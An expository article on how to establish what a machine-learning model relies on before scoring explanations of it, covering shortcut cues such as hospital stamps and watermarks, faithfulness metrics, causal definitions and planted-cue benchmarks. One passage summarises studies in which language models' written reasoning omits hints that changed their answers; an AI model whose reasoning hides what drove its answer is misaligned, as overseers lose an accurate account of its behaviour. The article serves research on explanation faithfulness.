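# How to establish what a model relies on before scoring an explanation of it

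## Explanations, and why they need an independent check

Machine-learning models such as neural networks turn an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at those numbers. Explanation methods try to show what led to a given output, using forms such as a coloured overlay on an image, a list of words, a paragraph of reasoning, or a description of activity inside the network. Doctors, auditors and developers use these explanations to judge whether a model works for good reasons, so they need to know whether the explanations are right. Checking this requires evidence of what the model relied on that does not come from the explanation method.

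The *target model* is the trained model whose behaviour is being explained, and the *explainer* is the method being evaluated. The *validator* is the procedure that establishes what the target model relied on. A *cue* is a specific feature of the input, such as a watermark or a suggested answer, whose influence on the model is being tested.

### An X-ray with a stamp

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital stamps a code in the corner of every image, and pneumonia is far more common there. The classifier can score well by using the lungs, the stamp, or both.

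In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system. When the researchers rebuilt the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both sites, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals nearly disappeared.

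So the network very probably exploited the difference between hospitals, but it is less clear which image features revealed the hospital. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but those maps came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital, so they don't show what the pneumonia network did with the token. The token also wasn't necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Later descriptions can overstate this evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, presents it as settled that a pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers.

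If an explainer's heat map highlights the stamped corner of the X-ray, it may be correctly showing that the classifier relies on the stamp. But the classifier may instead rely on the lungs, while the explainer highlights any patch with sharp edges. A heat map over the lungs is just as ambiguous, because the classifier could still rely on the stamp and the explainer could have missed it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sets out these four combinations and notes that a viewer who judges the heat map by its appearance reaches the correct conclusion in only one.

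The worry about sharp edges has experimental support. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures; in the second, it appeared on half of each; in the third, it never appeared. Networks from the first condition had clearly learned to use the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped predicting the animal. Networks from the second condition stayed at about 0.89 throughout. Yet five popular explainers gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in every condition. The watermark's presence in a test image accounted for 45–67% of the variation in that importance, while how informative it had been in training accounted for 2–3%, comparing the first two conditions.

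That comparison is the most reliable one. The networks trained without watermarks lost some accuracy when one appeared, so a high score there may be partly justified. Even a half-and-half network might detect the watermark in order to discount it, which counts as reliance in one sense but not in another. Still, tests run only on the networks that used the watermark would have given these explainers excellent scores. One of the five, layer-wise relevance propagation, owes part of its reputation to a case like that, in which it highlighted a photographer's tag on pictures of horses.

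### Kinds of explainer

*Attribution* methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as each pixel or word changes slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in output when it is added, over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP must also define what an absent feature looks like, and other methods make similar choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between methods to such choices. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was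 below 0.5.

Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is the text a language model generates before its answer. To test whether this text explains the answer, researchers add a hint to the question and count how often the text mentions the hint when the answer has moved towards it. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran this test on several families of models and found that they mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The mention rate also depends on which text researchers check. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and in 55.4% of them the hint appeared in the model's intermediate reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. A text that omits the hint is not necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short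 text must leave out much of the computation, and they found that larger generation budgets raised the mention rate to as much as 90% in some settings.

Other explainers analyze a network's *internal activity*. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people or other models then label each feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to label such features on chest X-rays by whether each one responds to disease or to a chest drain, a wire or burned-in text.

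A clear label for a component does not establish that the model relies on it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, located a single component of an image network that concentrated on corner text in 123 of 200 X-rays. Painting over the text shifted its attention towards the lungs. But when they disabled the component in a network trained for diagnosis, predictions changed for 4.9% of the images where it had attended to the corner and 5.2% of the rest. They infer that other components carry the same information, but a network that never used the corner text for its diagnosis would give the same figures.

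### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might trust a neat but wrong account of why a model rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

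A common way to score an explainer is to compare its output with features that human annotators marked as important. On the stamped X-rays, radiologists would outline the cloudy area of the lung. If the classifier relies on the stamp, this method gives no credit to a faithful heat map over the corner and full marks to an unfaithful one over the lung. The comparison measures whether the explainer's output matches what radiologists think a model *should* use. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply the correct explanation of a model's output, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explainer. An explainer also has to account for the model's mistakes, and human reasons for the right answer do not help with that.

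Measuring whether explanations help users does not establish whether they show what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model's answers when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the model works.

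The confusion persists in practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44.1% checked explanations against expert knowledge, and 23.5% either skipped the question of faithfulness or assumed the answer. They also used a language model to classify 617 research papers on explanation, of which 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

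Knowing which features predict the label in a dataset doesn't establish which ones a model relies on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. For example, a stamp can predict pneumonia perfectly in the training images without affecting a particular classifier's predictions.

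### Substitute scores

Without a known answer to compare against, researchers often score an explanation by querying the target model. Three such scores are widely used. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its chosen class on input $x$, for instance the probability of pneumonia, and let $R$ be the set of features the explanation picks out. Let $x_{\setminus R}$ be the input with those features deleted, and $x_R$ the input with only those features kept.

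*Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the chosen features go. Higher is better:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

*Sufficiency* measures how far it falls when only the chosen features stay. Lower is better:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

*Infidelity* applies to a full set of attributions $\phi$, one number per feature. It draws random changes $I$ to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much each change will lower the score, and averages the squared error of the prediction. Lower is better:

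$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

All three criteria can reasonably be called faithfulness, and they can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, using a model with four on-off features that outputs a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compare three explanations of the score of 20, taking each explanation's two highest-rated features as its chosen set.

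| Attributions | Chosen features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each score ranks a different explanation first because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. The model still scores 18 without feature 3 and 19 without feature 4, but it scores only 1 without both. Infidelity changes one feature at a time here, so it does not capture that drop, and it ranks first the explanation that matches the drops from changing single features. Comprehensiveness deletes both features together, so the pair counts as indispensable.

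Shanklin and colleagues built the example by hand, so it shows that reversals can occur, but not how often. It doesn't depend on a strange model, though, since switching a feature on never lowers the model's score. They conclude that the explanation scores test different claims: that the output depends on the chosen features, that the chosen features are enough to produce it, or that the attributions predict how it will change. Which claim matters depends on how the explanation is used. They consider the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-style method splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments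 and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, which is more than correcting either one of the listed reasons alone would remove.

None of the three scores can therefore be treated as the truth about the model without a check. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also require running the model on inputs with parts removed, so they may share errors with explainers that do the same.

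### What a faulty validator does to a score

Even a validator aimed at the right question will sometimes be wrong, and its errors land on the explainer's record. Suppose a validator labels a set of cases "relied", and the label is true for a fraction $q$ of them. Let $r$ be the rate at which the explainer mentions the cue in the true cases and $s$ (now a rate, no longer the model's score) the rate in the false ones. The rate that researchers observe is

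$$m = q \cdot r + (1 - q) \cdot s$$

If $q = 0.5$, $s = 0$ and the observed rate is 40%, the explainer appears to miss the cue in six cases out of ten. Solving for $r$ gives 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, because most of the apparent misses were cases with nothing to mention. Even a flawless explainer could score at most 50% under these conditions.

Tests with hints can easily produce false labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) takes questions that a model got wrong, asks them again with a hint towards the right answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The model samples its answers at random, and the two runs do not share their randomness, so some answers might have switched without the hint. The paper therefore claims only that it observed a switch. If a model switches on 20 questions out of 100, and would have switched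 on 10 of them anyway, $q$ is 0.5. *CRoS* (2026) lowers that risk by using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly and hinting at wrong answers, since a model seldom gives one particular wrong answer by chance.

The observed rate $m$ also contains errors, because a person or a classifier must judge whether each text mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same data and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Dividing by $q$ magnifies such differences. At $q = 0.5$, a 13-point spread in the observed rate becomes a 26-point spread in the corrected rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a related correction for imperfect tests in medical statistics, also becomes unstable when the test is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

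The correction also needs a value for $s$, which researchers cannot learn from the "relied" cases alone. With $q = 0.5$ and an observed rate of 40%, the true rate would be 60% if $s$ were 20%, but 40% if $s$ were 40%. A faulty validator can even reverse the ranking of two explainers. Suppose one mentions the cue in 80% of the cases where the model relied on it and in none of the others, while a second mentions it in half of all cases, whatever the model did. At $q = 0.5$, the first scores 40% and the second 50%. Researchers could detect the difference only by using cases in which the model certainly ignored the cue.

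## What it means for a model to rely on a cue

The statement that a classifier relies on a stamp can mean several different things, and an experiment that settles one of them may leave the others open. A researcher who suspects the stamp on the X-rays could be making any of these claims:

- The stamp predicts the label. In the dataset, pneumonia is more common among stamped images.
- The model encodes the stamp. Its internal activity contains enough information to tell whether the image had one.
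- The stamp is necessary. Without it, the output would have been different.
- The stamp is sufficient. It produces the output even when nothing else in the image supports that output.
- The stamp matters on average. Across many images, it affects the output.
- The stamp mattered in this case. It affected the output for this patient's image.

A cue can predict the label in the data without the model relying on it. The model can also encode the cue in its internal activity without relying on it, because that activity may not affect the output. The model relies on the cue if the cue is necessary or sufficient for its output, either on average or in a single case. Philosophers similarly distinguish general causes from particular ones. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer" from statements about what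 gave one particular smoker cancer.

### Encoded but unused

To find out whether a model encodes a cue, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that tries to predict the cue from the target model's internal activity. A probe can be accurate even when the model does not rely on the cue. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was almost identical for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

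Much of that information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter at random into half of the training strings, and probes could detect that letter too. These experiments removed any reason to use the cue, but they did not measure how the output responded to changes in the cue.

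Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, made that more direct test. They fitted probes to the activity of the language model Llama-2-7B to find the direction that best predicts a named person's birth year. They then swapped the activity along that direction between two people and measured how close the model's predicted decade came to the other person's. For the most accurate probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Penalizing large weights made the probe predict birth years less accurately but reduced the error after a swap to 7.1.

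This happens because ordinary least squares weights each independent direction of activity by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny association. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the Llama probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so overfitting may explain some of the gap. But they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could enumerate every input up to the maximum length. Swaps along other directions did change Llama's answers, so the failed swap doesn't mean that the model makes no use of birth year. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases the encoded information to see whether behaviour changes.

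### Four models that agree in training

Let $C = 1$ if an X-ray has the stamp and $T = 1$ if the lung is cloudy, with 0 otherwise. An output of 1 means pneumonia. Suppose every training image has both the stamp and a cloudy lung, or neither. Four different models then make identical predictions on every training image. The table describes them on an image with both, where all four output 1.

| Model | Does removing C change the output? | Does C alone produce the output? | Shapley value of C |
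|---|---|---|---|
| f = C | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| f = T | No | No | 0 |
| f = C OR T | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| f = C AND T | Yes | No | 0.5 |

The output of f = C depends only on the stamp, so the stamp is both necessary and sufficient for an output of 1. The stamp has no effect on f = T. With f = C OR T, the stamp is sufficient, since adding it to a clear lung gives 1, but it is not necessary, since a cloudy lung still gives 1 after the stamp is removed. With f = C AND T, the stamp is necessary, since removing it gives 0, but it is not sufficient, since adding it to a clear lung also gives 0.

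The last column gives the Shapley value, the averaged contribution on which SHAP is based. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and there are $d$ features in total, the value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The *baseline*, the value that stands in for an absent feature, is 0 here. With two features, the formula reduces to

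$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{C\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{C,T\}) - v(\{T\})\right]$$

In these models, the first bracket is 1 if C is sufficient and the second is 1 if C is necessary. Both models get 0.5, the OR model because its stamp is sufficient and the AND model because its stamp is necessary, so the number alone does not show whether a stamp is sufficient or necessary. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the features already present.

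No single column identifies the model. The necessity column is the same for f = C and the AND model, and the sufficiency column is the same for f = C and the OR model. Together, the two columns distinguish all four models, but filling them in requires a cloudy lung without a stamp and a clear lung with one, and neither occurred in training.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity as the probability that removing the cue would make the output disappear, given that both are present, and sufficiency as the probability that adding the cue would produce the output, given that both are absent. These definitions reproduce the table. Watson and colleagues also allow a simpler pair based only on observed frequencies. Sufficiency is how often the output is 1 when the cue is present, and necessity is how often the cue is present when the output is 1. On the training images, both frequencies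 are 100% for all four models, even f = T, which ignores the stamp, so they don't distinguish the models. But Watson and colleagues let the user choose which images to count. If the stamp and the cloudiness vary independently in those images, each present half the time, the two frequencies distinguish all four models.

The same problem affects Shapley values if the baseline changes. Suppose half of the training images are stamped, and an absent feature takes whatever values it had in training alongside the features that are present. If the stamp is present, the lung must be cloudy, so $v(\{C\})$ is 1 and the stamp's Shapley value is 0.25 in all four models.

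An average effect depends on the mix of images as well as on the model. Suppose a researcher adds the stamp to every training image that lacks it and removes it from every image that has it. The OR model's output changes only on the images that were unstamped, and the AND model's only on those that were stamped. If half of the images were stamped, each model's output changes on 50% of them. If only a tenth were stamped, the same OR model's output changes on 90% of the images and the same AND model's on 10%.

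### When either cue would be enough

On an image with both the stamp and a cloudy lung, removing either one leaves the OR model's output at 1. If a model relied only on cues that were necessary for its output, this one would rely on neither, yet its output falls to 0 when both are removed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that this problem affects tests that delete features one after another, because whichever input of an OR is removed first will appear useless.

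Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has troubled them for decades. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that without a cause, things would have happened differently. Lawyers use a similar "but-for" test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis did not test his theory against cases with two equal and simultaneous causes, because people have no clear judgement about them.

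Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing whether an event makes a difference under altered circumstances. In their example, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Their 2001 and 2005 definitions allow supposing that the match was not dropped. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Halpern's stricter 2015 revision allows other facts to be held fixed only as they actually were. Since the match did drop, only the lightning and the match together count as a cause, and each is part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause under all three definitions.

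The revision therefore separates OR from AND, which the earlier definitions do not. Halpern doesn't prove that it is the right definition, and says that one can only show a definition to be useful. A related measure, degree of responsibility, expresses the distinction as a number: 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of other variables that must be held fixed to reveal it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies it to the forest fire and gives the lightning and the match 1/2 each. By the same formula, the stamp's responsibility is 1/2 in the OR model and 1 in the AND model, although its Shapley value is the same in both. But its responsibility is also 1 when f = C, so responsibility doesn't identify the model either.

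Some cases that look like overdetermination have only one cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people say that Suzy broke it. Halpern shows that a description containing only the two throws and the broken bottle has the same structure as the forest fire. The description must also include whose rock hit to give the expected verdict. Similarly, a program could check for the stamp first and examine the lungs only if there isn't one. It would give the same output as the OR model on every possible image, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. A researcher would have to look at the intermediate steps to discover that the stamp alone determined the output.

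Most classifiers also produce a score, which may change even when the label does not. Under Lewis's later theory, published in 2000, a cause is anything that influences whether, when or how an event happens. If removing the stamp lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.99 to 0.95, the stamp would therefore count as a cause. Critics replied that this definition is too broad. Eating dinner before taking poison can make the death slower, but few people would call the dinner a cause of death. Almost any edit to an image changes a classifier's score a little, so researchers who use scores need to say how large a change matters.

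### When the cue is missing

The model f = C also relies on the stamp when the X-ray doesn't have one. Given an unstamped X-ray of a clear lung, it outputs 0 because the stamp is missing. A deletion test can't detect this reliance because there is no stamp to delete. With a baseline of zeros, the image is identical to the baseline, so every Shapley value is 0. Adding a stamp reveals the reliance, because the output changes to 1.

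*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit in a network as *encoding the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A unit that simply does not respond to the concept does not qualify. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without a green pixel, the usual heat map for the "no green" class highlighted red and blue pixels, which raise that class's score. It could not highlight a green pixel because the image had none. When they computed the heat map for the same class on an image with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score.

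A biased model can look repaired when it still relies on the absence of a cue. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. One version of the training penalised the network whenever a heat map for the benign class highlighted the patch. The resulting network reached 77% average accuracy on lesions without patches, close to the 81% of a network trained without the bias. But it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one, because it still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

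When the penalty also covered the heat map for the malignant class, the average on lesions without patches rose to 81%. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removed the bias, but much of it seems to have remained, because in their results adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%.

A validator can also mark a correct explanation wrong because it checks for the cue in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues describe images with a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A model may choose the "bottom" class because the top edge has no watermark, and a heat map highlighting the top edge would then be correct. They therefore count both edges as correct locations for both classes.

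A claim that a model relies on the absence of something must state what would be present instead, because every image lacks countless things. In a similar problem from philosophy, flowers die after a gardener fails to water them. The Queen didn't water them either, and they would have survived if she had, but people blame the gardener. Adding any of many strange objects to an X-ray might likewise change a model's output. To test whether the model relies on the absence of a stamp, researchers must specify the stamp, where it would go and why that comparison is relevant.

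### When a model needs a cue that predicts nothing

A model can also need an input that carries no information about the label. Suppose $y$ is what the model should predict and $n$ is random noise unrelated to it. The model receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

If $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the output is 1, which is correct. Replace $x_2$ with 0 and the output becomes 4. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $y$, but the model needs it to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then use age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

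*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what common explainers do in a case like this. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and several others give the suppressor a non-zero score, and keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier gives $x_2$ a weight $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of $x_1$. With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in size as the informative input's. The Pattern method, however, gives the suppressor a score of zero, because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, that output is $y$, which is unrelated to $x_2$.

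Whether the non-zero scores are mistakes depends on what they are meant to show. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the label, and by that standard any credit for $x_2$ is wrong. Such credit would mislead someone searching for the causes of a disease. But if the scores are meant to show which features the model's calculation depends on, the credit is right and Pattern's zero is wrong.

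Whether changing $x_2$ would change the output depends on what else changes with it. Editing $x_2$ while leaving $x_1$ alone changes the output. If the noise itself had been different, both inputs would have shifted by the same amount and the output would have stayed the same. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using a feature". A less drastic conclusion is that a researcher must say what is held fixed when the cue changes.

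If a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex, it may be using sex to predict performance or to remove an effect of sex from another input. A regulator would want to know which, but Haufe and colleagues note that attribution scores alone cannot show this. The watermark that appeared on half of the cats and half of the dogs poses the same problem.

### Testing the claim the explainer makes

A validator must therefore test the same claim that the explainer makes. Suppose an explainer is meant to find sufficient cues, and it highlights the stamp on an image that gives the OR model both a stamp and a cloudy lung. The explainer is right, but a validator that deletes the stamp would mark it wrong. The same rule applies to written reasoning. Tests with hints usually count a hint as influential only if adding it changed the answer, so they test necessity. If a model would have given the same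 answer without the hint, its text may still be correct to mention the hint, because the hint could have been sufficient. To call that mention a false alarm, researchers need evidence that the hint was neither necessary nor sufficient.

Following the rule may not improve the scores. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tested common explainers and found that many did not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

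One objection is that many explainers come with no definite claim to test. Haufe and colleagues complain that the paper introducing LIME never defined which features would be correct, so importance became whatever the algorithm computed. Watson and colleagues cite a similar criticism of Shapley values, that there is no standard way to turn one into a statement about the model's behaviour, so developers supply their own interpretation. If the only claim is that an explainer computed its own formula correctly, it will pass the test as long as its code has no bugs.

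Researchers should test the claim that users will act on. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier would still work without the stamps needs evidence about necessity, even if the explainer's developers never mentioned it. An explainer therefore has no single accuracy score, because the same heat map can be right for the hospital and wrong for a scientist looking for signs of disease. Words such as "because" in a model's written reasoning cover several claims about reliance at once, so researchers must choose an interpretation before scoring the text.

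## Planting a cue the model must use

One way to know what a model relies on is to leave it no alternative. Researchers add a cue to the training data, make everything else a poor guide to the labels, and train a model. If it still predicts the labels well, it must be using the cue. The argument goes like this:

1. No classifier that ignores the cue can exceed a certain accuracy, $p^*$.
2. This classifier exceeds $p^*$.
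3. Therefore, this classifier uses the cue.

Zhou and colleagues make the first premise true by changing the labels as well as planting a cue. Stamping the X-rays of patients with pneumonia would not be enough on its own, because a model could still use the lungs to identify who is ill.

### Relabelling the images

Start with unmarked X-rays, each labelled "ill" or "healthy". For every image, a program keeps the label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. It then adds a watermark to each image whose new label is "ill". A classifier that ignores the watermark can at best work out the original label, which matches the new one with probability $r$. If $r$ is below 0.5, it does better by always giving the opposite answer. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

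$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a classifier that scores 95% must be using the watermark, since one that used only the lungs could score at most 80%. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random and the lungs don't help predict them, but the watermark still predicts them perfectly.

The proof requires accuracy on new images, because a large network can memorise the flipped labels of the images it trained on. It also requires that nothing except the watermark depends on the new label. For example, if the program that adds the watermark also compresses those images more heavily, compression artefacts all over the picture will also indicate the label.

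On a small test, a classifier could beat $p^*$ by luck. If it gets $k$ of $N$ new images right, the chance of doing at least that well without the watermark is no more than

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 20 correct answers out of 20 with $p^* = 0.5$, this probability is about one in a million. With $p^* = 0.8$ it is about one in 87, so a researcher who trained 100 such models could expect one to pass by chance. A larger test would make such passes less likely.

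The proof shows that the model uses the watermark on some images, not on every image. The setup also gives a minimum for how many. Each original image could have ended up with or without the watermark, because the relabelling is random. Let $a$ be the share of images for which the model answers correctly in both versions. For the rest, it either gives the same answer to both versions, and is then right at most $p^*$ of the time, or gets both wrong. Its overall accuracy $p$ is therefore at most $a + (1-a)p^*$, which means that

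$$a \ge \frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*}$$

At 95% accuracy and $r = 0.8$, the watermark must determine the model's answer on at least 75% of the images. The model might ignore it on up to 25%, and the proof doesn't identify which images those are. At the same accuracy with $r = 0.5$, the minimum rises to 90%, which is one reason to prefer coin-flip labels when scoring explanations of single predictions.

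### Where a correct explanation may point

A model can use the absence of a watermark as evidence, so Zhou and colleagues count every pixel that any of the possible watermarks could have changed, even in images that have no watermark. If the program places the watermark at random inside a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts. This makes the known answer coarse, because the model uses something in the rectangle but might use only a single letter of the watermark.

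Zhou and colleagues also hold that pixels outside this region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. Those pixels do contain no information about a coin-flip label, but the network can still use them in its calculation. One of the marks in their experiments dims the centre of a photograph. A network could detect the dimming by comparing the centre with its surroundings, which would then act like the suppressor variables described earlier. An explainer that gave the surroundings some credit would describe the calculation correctly but still receive a lower score.

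### Planting words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant cues in text while keeping most of the original data. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. In the simplest, one of two invented words decides the label. In another, those words count only if a third invented word is also present. In the last, both words appear and their order decides the label.
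2. Copy some real examples, such as film reviews, insert the invented words, and set the label by the rule, whatever the review says. Add the copies to the original data, which grows by 20%. Make a separate test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Verify that the first model uses the shortcut.
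5. Have each explainer rank the words in the test examples by importance.
6. Count how many of the planted words come out on top.

The fourth step is two tests. The model trained on the mixed data should get nearly all the synthetic examples right, and the model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on them. Bastings and colleagues ran these tests with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, and with BERT, a transformer. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, every model trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and every model trained without it scored 50%.

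The second test checks that the ordinary words in a review don't give away the synthetic labels. It can only show that one model fails to predict the labels from those words, but because the labels are chosen at random, no model could do better than chance. In effect, the synthetic examples are relabelled data with $r = 0.5$, mixed into ordinary data. Mixing them in produces a more realistic model than relabelling everything, because the model still has to learn the original task. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

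The tests are weaker for two-word shortcuts. Every synthetic test example that contains the deciding word also contains its partner, so a model that ignored the partner would pass both tests. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting single shortcut words into some ordinary training examples without changing the labels, but neither test measures whether this worked. Their scoring still gives an explainer only half marks for finding one of the two words, even if the model used only one. Testing the model on examples that contain the deciding word without its partner would show whether it relies on both.

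### When the old cues still work

If the data are not relabelled, the model may still have other ways to reach the answer, even when a planted cue predicts the label perfectly. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of empty skies and forests correctly, which they took as proof that it had learned the association. Their ideal explanation attributed the prediction entirely to the background, with no credit to the animal.

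Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it scored well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. The 97% shows that the background was sufficient, but the ideal explanation also assumes that the animal played no part, which the test does not establish. A model that can use either cue is the OR model from the previous section, with a background in place of the stamp. An explainer that highlighted the dog would score lower for an answer that may well have been correct. Zhou and colleagues add that cutting out the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, so even the background can reveal the animal.

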